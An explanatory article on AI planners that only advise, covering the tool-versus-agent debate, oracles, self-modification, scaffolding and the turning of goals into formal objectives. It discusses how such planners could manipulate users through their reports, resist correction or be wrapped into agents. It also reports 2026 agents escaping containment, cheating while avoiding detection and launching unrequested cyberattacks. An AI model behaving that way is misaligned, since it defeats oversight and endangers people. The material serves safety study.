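# The safety of AI planners that only advise, and the problem of putting their goals into formal terms

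## The proposal for an AI that shows plans instead of carrying them out

An advisory planner is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that works out plans for a person and describes what each plan would bring about. It does not carry out the plans or rewrite its own program. A route finder on a phone is a simple, familiar example. It proposes a route, and the driver chooses whether to follow it. Since 2011, people have argued over a planner of this kind that would be more capable than human experts on nearly any subject.

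The best-known argument for building an AI that only shows plans is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which presents such an AI as a safer route to advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) answers that the proposal sounds safe mainly because it is in English. It argues that a phrase such as "describe the consequences to the user" hides hard problems that become apparent when someone tries to write it as mathematics.

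### How the dispute began

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute, where Yudkowsky worked, studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. As Karnofsky understood its position, an AGI would probably have a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a score, and would reshape the world to raise that score, and people would be unable to stop it. The outcome would therefore depend on the rule, so the institute wanted to develop a theory of how to write a "Friendly" one, in reasonable harmony with what humans want.

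Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do this safely. Even if a team had a formal argument for the Friendliness of its design and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but his intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way. He therefore wanted a design in which a person sees each proposal before anything happens.

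He had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute, first by phone and then by email. The published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), starts from the idea that anyone who can program a computer to calculate how the world would respond to different actions can also program it to print the calculation and do nothing further. Karnofsky's first sketch of such a program had two lines. One passed a data set and a hypothetical action to a prediction function, and the other printed the result.

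### Tools and agents

Karnofsky calls the two designs "tool" and "agent" and defines each as a two-step program. Both first calculate, from an existing data set D, the action A that would maximise some parameter P. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation in a form that the user can follow, including what A is, which intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score high on P.

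The tool's two steps include no instruction to make P high in the world. Karnofsky therefore considers it a "category error" to say that such a program wants anything, and he sees no reason to expect its summary to deceive. The program may still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he regards that as an ordinary software fault, which the user can notice and correct.

Karnofsky bases his proposal on Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user enters a destination, gets directions and a map of where they lead, and can then add a constraint or correct the destination if the map shows the wrong place. The software does not drive the car. Karnofsky's planner, which he and Tallinn came to call the "Google Maps AGI", would work the same way for any kind of goal.

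Karnofsky also expected that advanced AI would by default show plans rather than carry them out, because nearly all software already worked this way. Even Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its top candidate answers with a score for each. Yudkowsky responded with counterexamples. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the small part of software that needs their approval and overlook the rest. Events since then have favoured Yudkowsky's view, since developers now sell AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own alongside chatbots that only answer. But Karnofsky's claim about safety does not depend on his forecast, because a safer design can still be less widely used.

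### An example: shortening emergency waits

In a hypothetical example, a hospital asks an advisory planner how to shorten waits in its emergency department. Patients currently queue at the door for 20 minutes, register, and then wait another 60 minutes for treatment. The planner has two candidate plans. Plan A adds a triage doctor, who assesses patients soon after they register. Plan B adds no staff and only registers patients later, so they spend most of their wait at the door, before the hospital's computer has any record of them.

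| | Minutes at the door | Minutes after registration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Plan A: add a triage doctor | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Plan B: register patients later | 65 | 20 | 85 |

An agent that controlled the staff rota and the registration desk would carry out its top-scoring plan. A tool would instead show that plan to a manager, along with the predicted times and the alternative. Plan A is better by 20 minutes if time is counted from the door, but Plan B is better by 25 minutes if it is counted from registration.

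### The program, line by line

On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky sent Tallinn a fuller version of his program. It is pseudocode, a sketch in the style of a programming language that no computer could run as it stands. With the variable names changed a little, it reads:

```
score = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())
for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = prediction_function(action, data)
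    if score(outcome) > best_score:
        best_score = score(outcome)
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a scoring rule. Karnofsky calls the function that does this "human-quality", so it should interpret "shorten the waits" as well as a competent assistant would. Suppose it returns the rule "count the minutes saved between arrival and treatment". The planner then uses that rule as its objective, which means it ranks plans by it. An objective is formal when a program can apply it to any plan and get a score or a verdict without a person to interpret it.

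The loop then goes through a fixed list of actions. For each one, `prediction_function` takes the action and a fixed body of data, larger than any human could process, and returns what would happen if someone performed the action. The part of a system that makes such predictions is its world model. In the hospital's case it returns a total wait of 65 minutes for Plan A and 85 for Plan B. The scoring rule gives Plan A 15 points, for the 15 minutes it saves against today's 80, and gives Plan B minus 5. The program keeps whichever action has the highest score so far. Written as a formula, the loop computes

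a* = argmax U(f(a, D)), over all actions a,

where D is the data, f the prediction function, U the scoring rule, and "argmax" means the action that makes the score largest. Looking through possible plans for one that scores well is called search.

The last line passes the winning plan to `report`, which breaks it into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions. This report is all that the manager sees of the planner's work.

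Karnofsky believed that only `prediction_function` would have to surpass what people and computers could already do. He expected programmers to develop it by working out how humans predict and running the same method on better hardware. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn picked that one. Tallinn argued that if the planner is a true AGI, its general intelligence has to be inside the prediction function, so every potential problem is hidden there. Karnofsky saw the function as only a calculation that takes an action and some data and returns a prediction. He argued that people estimate the consequences of acts all the time without performing them.

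Tallinn has the stronger argument here, at least about the pseudocode. None of the lines Karnofsky wrote acts on the world, but almost all of the intelligence is in code he did not write. Whether `prediction_function` would be as inert as a formula depends on how somebody eventually builds it.

### The four parts that the program leaves unexplained

Yudkowsky extends the complaint from one function to the whole design, in which he counts four "magical" components. He calls a component magical until someone has said how it works, and he says he does not mean the word as an insult.

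The planner must understand what the user wants, which Karnofsky's first line assumes. The hospital's manager said "waits" without saying when they start, and the function must somehow measure them from when patients come through the door, not from when they register. The planner also needs a world model. To predict that a triage doctor would cut the wait by 15 minutes, it needs a usable model of how patients, staff and beds affect one another. For larger requests, it needs a model of whole economies or of human biology.

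The pseudocode has no planning element, because the loop tries every action. No serious planner can do that, and Google Maps does not. Even forty yes-or-no decisions about rotas, beds and opening hours give a hospital about a trillion combinations. A real planner needs a way to find good plans without examining nearly all the others, and the resulting plan will depend on that method as well as on the objective.

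The AI still has to explain the plan to the user. One sentence would be enough for Plan A, but for a plan with thousands of steps, something has to determine which consequences to tell the manager about and how to describe them. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), a response to Karnofsky's definitions, Stuart Armstrong thought that this ability to summarise was nearly the whole problem.

Karnofsky could fairly reply that he never called these parts easy. Both designs he compared would need an objective, a world model and a search, and he argued that the tool gives people a chance to catch mistakes because it produces a report instead of acting. That reply works for those three parts, but it is weaker for the explanation, which an agent doesn't need and the tool's advantage depends on.

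### Tools and oracles

Before Karnofsky wrote, researchers had already discussed a similar system called an oracle, an AI whose only output is answers to questions. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) argued against the common suggestion that an oracle would need no goals because it would merely answer. It would need goals to decide how to think, since it has to choose which information to acquire, which problem-solving strategies to use, and which of an enormous number of possible answers to give. Yudkowsky said that getting a powerful system to affect the world only through answers, and only in the way its programmers meant, was a large part of the Friendliness problem, though he did not say that building an oracle was impossible.

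In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined various methods of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow approach. According to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, they concluded that oracles are probably safer than AGIs that are free to act.

In 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that his planner was a form of oracle, but by 2012 he had separated the two. He wrote that the oracles in the institute's discussions came in two versions. One was an unfriendly AI with its own utility function, kept in a box by human guards who hoped to control it by force. The other had a utility function carefully designed to leave it "wishing" to answer helpfully, and he thought that designing this function would probably be as hard as designing a Friendly one. A tool, as he conceived it, had no overarching goal to restrain or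 perfect. He was also not persuaded by the 2008 argument. His reply, which appears in full in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was that the passage was vague and ignored the analogy with existing software, which suggested to him that powerful optimisation could run in tool mode.

Commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed about how clearly tools differ from oracles. One argued that an oracle has a lasting goal, such as giving good advice, that extends beyond the current question, while a tool only reports which plans score highest on P. Another thought that a tool was just an oracle with the task of proposing plans, and observed that much depends on what P measures. In the hospital example, if P counts the minutes that patients would wait under a plan, persuading the manager earns no points. But if P counts the minutes that patients will actually wait once the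 manager has read the report, persuasive wording raises the score, and the tool begins to resemble an oracle with a goal of its own. Karnofsky's definition permits either reading. Yudkowsky classes the design as an oracle, calling it a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle".

### What the two sides left to settle

Tallinn took two questions from the exchange: whether the Google Maps AGI is safe, and whether research like the institute's is relevant to it. He believed that he and Karnofsky roughly agreed that the system was not safe, because either malice or a bug could lead to its misuse. Karnofsky agreed about malice. He had already called the planner enormously dangerous, since it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. But he thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people check his power. The first question is therefore whether an advisory planner is safe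 when nobody is trying to do harm with it.

Yudkowsky's reply raises a second question about whether anyone can put the planner's goals into formal terms. These goals include the user's goal, such as shorter waits, and the planner's own task of truthfully informing the user about a plan.

The third question is whether building planners instead of agents would remove the need for alignment work, the research and engineering meant to make an AI system pursue what its users or designers intend. Karnofsky expected a working tool to be so useful that it would make earlier Friendliness theory moot. Yudkowsky expected that building the tool would take mostly the same kind of team.

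## Withholding action and self-modification

An advisory planner is barred from carrying out plans and from self-modification, meaning any change to its own program, parameters or objective. These two bans remove different dangers and fail in different ways, and a developer can adopt either one without the other. For example, a factory robot acts without rewriting itself, and a program could edit its own code but take no action beyond printing text.

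### What the ban on action removes

In its simplest form, the ban means that the planner has no actuators, the parts through which a system changes its surroundings, such as motors or a login to the hospital's rota software. The planner's only output goes to a screen.

A planner that only advises still uses resources to calculate. In the 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn's main worry about an oracle was that the search for an answer could itself do damage, in the extreme case by turning the whole planet into computing hardware. He later proposed a test in which the oracle is asked a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science, and the designer must name the mechanism that prevents harmful side effects from the work. Karnofsky's program would only run data through the hardware and algorithms it already had, with no authority to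 obtain more. A ban on action therefore has to cover the means of calculation as well as carrying out the plan, and a planner with a fixed allowance of computing time will sometimes stop without a good answer.

Data raises a similar problem, because gathering it can be an action too. The data set in Karnofsky's program is fixed, so a planner that needs more data would display what it suggests collecting, how and why, and leave the decision to the user. In the hospital's case, it might report that it predicts the queue at the door poorly and propose that a nurse write down arrival times for a week. Karnofsky would also allow a few simple actions that people had judged safe in advance, such as lookups through Google's programming interface. He expected that people would later skip the review for kinds of data collection that had gone well. Each exemption weakens the ban on action a little,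 and somebody has to distinguish harmless data collection, which probably includes looking up a street map, from kinds that aren't harmless, such as trying a drug on patients.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his co-authors give an account of agency that helps to show how much safety this buys. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI system needs three properties before it poses the danger of people losing control of it:

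- Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has none.
- Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another when all else is equal.
- Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and the ability to reason from what is known.

All three come in degrees. Bengio and colleagues claim that eliminating any one of them would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk.

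The ban on action reduces the planner's affordances but not its intelligence, which it needs to be useful, and does little to reduce its goal-directedness. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed by this definition. A classifier trained only to match its observations has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designer artificially gives one class twice the weight of another. Karnofsky's loop ranks a wait of 65 minutes above one of 85 because the user asked for short waits, so it has a preference of this kind while it answers. Bengio and colleagues add that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state to track it. The pseudocode has no such state between questions, although a real planner might.

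The ban also doesn't remove all of the planner's affordances. Bengio and colleagues note that even a system confined to a sealed computer environment has some, because it interacts with its operators. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* describes the planner as a program with a webcam for input, a monitor for output, and a criterion defined over some combination of the monitor, the people looking at it and the rest of the world. On that description, the manager is one route by which the planner's output reaches the emergency department.

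Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example, has effects of this sort. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that directions are meant to be followed. When very many drivers follow them, the traffic changes, and routes that are best for each driver separately can make driving in an area worse for everyone. This happens without deception or an actuator. The ban on action puts a reader and some delay between the output and its effects, which helps if the reader can tell a bad plan from a good one.

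Bengio and colleagues do not think that limiting affordances is enough by itself. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, may only output probabilities, and they would also train it so that it acquires no goals. They include the second restriction for redundancy, which they consider essential when agency is a matter of degree. Even with no actuators, Karnofsky's planner has more choice over its output than Scientist AI does, because a report on a staffing plan can be worded in many ways, while a probability has only one best estimate.

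### When self-modification is harmless

If a program can rewrite itself, the tests its developers did on the original may not apply to the rewritten version. Tallinn told Karnofsky that it becomes very hard to ensure that a system has no side effects once it can inspect and rewrite its own source code.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when such rewriting does harm. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world together with the strategy, or the utility function, that it will use from the next step on. The utility function scores each moment between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The agent can change itself in any way at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real system could do.

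Whether an AI that can modify itself will change itself for the worse depends on two details of how it values the future. The first is whether it scores later events with its present utility function or with the one it will have by then. The second is whether it predicts those events by assuming that its present strategy will keep choosing its actions or that the new one will.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and scores 1 for a win. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that it now wins 60% of its games and would win 5% after the change, because every move would then have the same utility. The value it expects from each later game is as follows.

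| Type of agent | Scores later games with | Expects later moves from | If it keeps its goal | If it replaces its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | either strategy | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present strategy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | its present goal | its new strategy | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each row. For a hedonistic agent, replacing the goal is always optimal, because it then expects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the largest total there can be. An ignorant agent sees no difference between the two choices, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only changes that are harmless by the standard of its original goal. In symbols,

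Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where h is the history so far, π₁ the original strategy, πₜ the strategy in use at step t, and Q₁ the total that the original utility function leads the agent to expect once it allows for changes to itself. The proof goes step by step. A new strategy that would do worse after some possible observation lowers the expected value of adopting it, so an agent that has chosen optimally up to then does not adopt it.

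Self-modification is therefore harmless, in this model, if and only if the agent foresees what the change will do and judges the result by its present goal. The theorem's stated limits are that it assumes the agent knows which of its actions alter it, and that it covers changes to the utility function but not tampering with the chessboard program that reports the wins. The safe kind of agent will also resist correction if its designers wrote the wrong utility function and want to fix it. If its goal was meant to improve through learning, the agent would prefer to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

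If developers ban an advisory planner from modifying itself, they do not need to establish which row of the table it belongs in. A planner that cannot write to its own files cannot act on an incentive to change them. Everitt and colleagues were wary of relying on barriers, because it would be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from getting around them, and they preferred agents with no incentive to try. But they had in mind agents that can act in many ways. A planner whose only output is a screen has fewer ways to reach its own code, so withholding action helps to enforce the ban on self-modification. Withholding action also leaves developers free to replace a bad objective, since the planner has no direct way to stop them.

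Yudkowsky thought that giving up self-modification would eliminate "only one dimension of the work". The team could put less emphasis on the mathematics of systems that reason about themselves, but it would still have to build the world model and identify the user inside it. He also thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle without having it improve itself. The theorem doesn't address whether anyone can build such a planner.

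### Retraining, and code that people run

The ban still allows developers to update the planner. If it keeps underestimating the queue at weekends, for example, they can collect weekend data, train a new version, test it and install it. The parameters change, but people have decided on the change and have had a chance to examine the result. A planner that adjusted its own parameters after every question, with nobody checking, would breach the ban as this design defines it. Everitt and colleagues define self-modification differently. In their framework, a standard learning algorithm follows a single strategy even while its responses evolve, so ordinary learning is not self-modification.

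Code that the planner proposes and people then run is harder to classify. Tallinn argued that the obvious way to make such a planner more powerful is to ask it how to improve its own source code, and he expected a developer unconcerned with safety to try this first. Karnofsky thought the owner was more likely to ask for medical advances or superweapons. He also doubted that the planner would find changes it knew to be improvements, because human prediction evolved through millions of years of real-world trial and error, which the planner could not repeat.

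A ban on self-modification provides its intended protection only when people read and understand a change the planner proposes before they install it, as they would in an ordinary engineering decision. If they install thousands of lines of code because the tests passed, the planner has in effect rewritten itself, even though the ban has not formally been broken.

In 2012 Karnofsky went further than proposals and suggested that a tool could be plugged into a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and yields a new tool. This keeps the ban on action but suspends the ban on self-modification while the process runs. The stopping rule limits how long the process lasts but not what kind of program it produces, so somebody would have to examine the new planner as if a stranger had written it.

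A further difficulty is that a capable planner has to write programs. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and a planner that outdoes humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code. People found the method without modifying their brains, so writing a helper program is not self-modification. But a helper program that took over most of the planning would amount to a new planner, and the usual wording of the ban does not distinguish the two.

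### A planner with no concept of itself

Both bans restrict what the planner can do, whereas *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, would restrict what it can know. Byrnes imagines a system that learns to predict data about the world, perhaps everything on the internet, and builds a world model in which nothing is marked as "me". If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from news stories that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it does not conclude that it is that project.

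Users cannot talk to such a system directly, because it has no notion of receiving questions or giving answers. Instead, a simple interface program searches its world model. To find a cure for cancer, the program searches for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The system writes the scenario to disk and stops, and people then try the treatment it describes. A hospital could request the most likely scenario in which an emergency department like its own cuts the total wait to 50 minutes.

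A planner barred from acting and from modifying itself could still work out that its report will influence the manager, and choose its wording for that influence. Byrnes reasons that this requires the system to know both what it is doing and what effects that has in the world. He would keep it from knowing what it is doing. He argues that a system could not engage in manipulation or self-preservation if it did not know that it was a calculation happening somewhere in the universe. Users could still ask for improvements to the system by describing it in the third person and asking how scientists might make that type of machine better.

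If the system keeps reading the news after its cancer cure becomes famous, it will start to predict what the well-known oracle in Mexico would say, and its forecast about Alzheimer's disease may depend on that oracle's answer. Byrnes proposes asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle. He also concedes that a scenario can leave out what matters most. For example, cancer might disappear because a plague kills everyone, and the output might omit the plague as an irrelevant detail. He would rely on follow-up questions to catch such omissions, but these help only if the user thinks of the right ones.

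The more serious objection is that, although self-unawareness is desirable, there is no accepted method for producing it or testing for it. Byrnes called the proposal preliminary brainstorming. After readers replied, he withdrew his claim that any fixed computation from input to output would be self-unaware, and he accepted that one of his three examples was not obviously correct. One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would be reasonably likely to solve the problems of agency, but saw no way to tell in advance whether a given system would be one. People often predict the world better when they know that they affect it, and the same applies to a predictor that learns from the internet.

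### Turning an adviser into an agent

Even a perfectly passive planner can become part of an agent. Tallinn called the design inherently unstable because someone need only connect it to a trivial "master program" with a measurable goal. Such a program is a scaffold, ordinary code around a model that decides what to ask it and what to do with its output. In the style of Karnofsky's pseudocode, it might read:

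```
repeat:
    plan = planner(goal, data)
    execute(plan)
    data = data + observations()
```

Tallinn's example was a master program that repeatedly queries the AI for the best packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that extending an advisory system into an agent was probably trivial. Bengio and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own Scientist AI. A user who keeps asking what an agent would do next, carries out the answers and feeds back the results has built an agent, perhaps without meaning to. They propose using a second copy of the system to estimate the probability of harm from each question and answer, and to block those above a threshold. They also say that technical measures are not enough and that laws and treaties would be needed too.

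Whether a planner only advises therefore depends on how it is installed, not on the model itself. The hospital's planner is an adviser as long as nobody connects it to the rota software, and whether anyone connects it depends mostly on what they stand to gain.

### The advantages of acting

Gwern argues that people stand to gain a great deal by letting an AI act on its own, for two reasons. The first is speed. Under Amdahl's law, if one step takes a share s of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/s times as fast. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed. The second reason is that people may stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders.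 Later, the humans picked among moves that programs suggested. Gwern reports that by around 2007, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the human on the other team, some as trivial as a misclick.

The other reason concerns intelligence. Some data is more worth learning from than other data, so a system that can choose what to look at and what to try will learn more from less. Researchers who examine a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, so it can match the tool where other actions don't help and do better where they do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

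The proof is sound, but it compares only the best attainable performance, and a developer might accept a somewhat worse planner for a large gain in safety. The argument about intelligence is also weaker against advisory planners than it seems. Many of the "actions" that Gwern lists take place inside the machine, as when a network selects which part of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, or which stored examples to learn from next. The ban on action allows all of these. It rules out experiments on the world and the use of outside resources such as live databases, while the ban on self-modification prevents the system from redesigning itself unsupervised. An advisory planner can therefore keep much of the advantage, and it loses the most where learning requires trying things out.

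Yudkowsky reaches a conclusion like Gwern's from the software that existed in 2012. Factory robots act directly instead of guiding a worker's movements through bracelets with blinking lights. He explains that human advice usually costs more than it is worth, and that programs rely on it mainly for things people can do and programs cannot yet. In some theorem provers, for example, a person suggests a route to the proof and the program follows it.

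Karnofsky had considered the possibility that people would build agents to gain power ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone who does so is ignoring the conventional wisdom that a computer should not act in the world until people are very sure it will help. Such a builder would not stop to use a theory of Friendliness either, because it would slow the project down, so the remedy would have to be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against the Singularity Institute's research plan, but it is a weak defence of the bans because it assumes that the people who drop them are reckless or greedy. The pressures Gwern describes affect ordinary firms, whose customers want a system that gets them to their destination and have little interest in one that gives directions.

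The engineer K. Eric Drexler offers a different picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, including the development of new services. AI could then speed up AI research across many separate systems, without any single system rewriting itself. Agents would be one class of product among others. Strongly self-modifying agents would lose their usefulness even as they became easier to build, because by then the world would already have superintelligent capabilities from other sources. Drexler also holds that superintelligent systems can safely provide planning services, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

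Drexler and Gwern disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the harm from waiting for a person to decide varies so much between decisions. In high-frequency trading, a second's delay is ruinous. A hospital that will use its new staffing plan for a year loses almost nothing if the manager takes a week to think about it. The ban on action should last longest for large, infrequent decisions, where a bad plan would also do the most harm, and be lifted first for the many small steps of carrying a plan out.

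### What happened after 2012

For some years, events favoured Karnofsky's prediction. Chat assistants made general-purpose AI familiar to the public, and they answered in text and left people to act. In the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), one participant credited Karnofsky with having in a way foreseen this boom, but judged that Gwern's prediction was proving right in the end, since developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could for the economic value.

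That judgement has held up. By February 2025 Bengio and colleagues said the leading companies were increasingly focused on generalist agents. In September 2026 Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, treated practice at acting through software tools as a normal part of training models. Karnofsky was still right that a general AI could run in tool mode. The evidence for Gwern's second claim, that acting makes systems more intelligent, is less clear. Bengio describes another kind of training by trial and error, in which a model learns to reason privately before it answers problems whose solutions can be checked. The method comes from the study of agents, as Gwern would have predicted, but a model trained this way can still do nothing except answer.

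In 2026, AI agents broke out of their containment, cheated on tasks while trying to avoid detection, and launched unrequested cyberattacks. Bengio hypothesizes that this behaviour comes from two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and pick up patterns of goal pursuit from it. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then turns them into systems that select actions for their effects. After training ends, they still behave as if rewards were coming.

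If Bengio is right, an advisory planner built today from a leading model would be goal-directed because of its training, a disadvantage that Karnofsky's pseudocode did not have. Removing its tools would reduce its affordances, but its goal-directedness would remain and could show up in its only output, the report.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control. They rank systems by autonomy, from a model that has no influence on what the surrounding program does next to one that writes and runs its own new code, and they oppose the top level. Their position allows much that an advisory planner rules out, including systems that call software tools within limits set by a person. A hospital could accept this position and still let the planner book the triage doctor once the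 manager had agreed to Plan A.

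## Turning a goal stated in English into a formal objective

When a hospital manager asks an advisory planner to "shorten the waits", the planner cannot rank staffing plans until something has turned that phrase into a formal objective. Karnofsky assumes that his program has a function that does this. Programmers have several formal languages for stating goals. These differ in what they can express, but a programmer can state the wrong goal precisely in any of them.

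### The hospital's goal in five notations

A programmer can write the objective by hand as a utility function. Two candidates for the hospital are

U₁ = −(minutes from registration to treatment)

U₂ = −(minutes from arrival to treatment)

where the minus sign makes a shorter wait score higher. U₁ favours Plan B, which registers patients later, and U₂ favours Plan A, which adds a triage doctor. The two functions differ by one word, and nothing in the notation marks either of them as a mistake.

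Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that utility functions can represent any preferences that rank every pair of outcomes without cycles. They can also settle conflicts between rules, which a list of rules cannot. But whoever writes the function has to put a number on everything that matters. If the hospital's objective also includes money, someone must decide how many minutes of reduced waiting justify a doctor's salary.

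The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for planning software, works with facts and actions. As *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each task needs two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can hold of them, and the actions, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the particular objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, set out the mathematics underneath. A state s is the set of facts that are true, and an action a changes it to

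γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which removes the facts that the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true. A plan succeeds if it leads to a state that contains every goal fact.

In the hospital, a "treat" action might have the precondition "registered" and the effect "treated". The goal that every patient ends up treated is then easy to write, but Plan A, Plan B and today's arrangement all achieve it, because basic PDDL has no minutes. A later version, PDDL 2.1, has numbers, durations and a line that names a quantity to optimise:

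```
(:goal (and (treated patient1) (treated patient2)))
(:metric minimize (minutes-since-registration))
```

With this line, the planner picks Plan B. A problem file can use only the vocabulary of its domain, so nobody can write the better line if the domain file has no quantity for time spent at the door.

Temporal logic describes how events must follow one another. Its best-known form is linear temporal logic (LTL), into which Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, translate requirements written in English. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an infinite sequence of moments at each of which certain basic statements hold. Besides "not" and "and", LTL has four operators. X φ means that φ holds at the next moment, G φ that it always holds, F φ that it eventually holds, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. LTL has no clock, but if each step stands for five minutes, then 30 minutes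 is six steps. "Every registered patient is seen within 30 minutes" becomes

G(registered → (treated ∨ X treated ∨ XX treated ∨ … ∨ XXXXXX treated)),

where "∨" means "or", "seen" means that treatment has started, and each patient has a separate copy of the formula.

Plan B satisfies this formula because its patients wait 20 minutes after registering, and Plan A violates it because its patients wait 45. If "arrived" replaces "registered", both plans violate it. That verdict is accurate but doesn't help the manager much, because a formula can only accept or reject a plan and doesn't show that Plan A would save 15 minutes compared with today. A hospital could also satisfy the "registered" version by never registering anybody, since "if registered, then treated soon" is true of every unregistered patient.

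| Formal objective | Plan A | Plan B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise minutes from registration | 45 | 20 | Plan B |
| Minimise minutes from arrival | 65 | 85 | Plan A |
| Every registered patient seen within 30 minutes | violates | satisfies | Plan B |
| Every arriving patient seen within 30 minutes | violates | violates | neither |

Reward code is an ordinary program that computes a score, and a developer can have a language model write it from an English description. It can express any goal that a computer can calculate from the available data, including weights, deadlines and exceptions. For the hospital, a model might write:

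```
def reward(patient):
    return -(patient.treated_at - patient.registered_at)
```

This would run without errors. The hospital's computer has no record of patients before they register, so a model looking for the start of the wait in the data would find `registered_at` but no field for arrival. Ordinary code is also harder to check because it is less restricted. Software can always determine whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, but no general method can determine whether two programs always compute the same score.

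With a reward model, nobody has to write the goal down. People compare pairs of outcomes, and developers fit a function R to their choices, usually so that

P(a person prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(x) − R(y)))

matches how often people chose x. Hibbard favours learning human values statistically, because he thinks people cannot adequately describe them by any set of rules. But a reward model can learn only the distinctions that its comparisons contain. In today's hospital every patient stands at the door for 20 minutes, so the two ways of timing the wait always differ by the same 20 minutes and rank any two past days alike. However many past days the manager compares, the answers will not reveal which timing matters. The two first disagree over Plan B, when the reward model is already in use.

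### Why correcting the clock is not enough

If somebody notices the mistake and makes the planner count from arrival, it might then propose shortening the measured wait by turning ambulances away at busy times, or by having doctors start each treatment with a ten-second greeting and come back an hour later.

Yudkowsky illustrated this pattern in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building. The device cannot take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

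The owner never considered an explosion, because people don't think of plans that they would rate as terrible. Each patch rules out one such plan and leaves the others. He wanted his mother alive, unhurt, not traumatised and still in touch with her family, and he would have accepted some kinds of harm to other people but not all. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The device even has a regret button and is set to avoid futures in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam kills him before he can reach the button.

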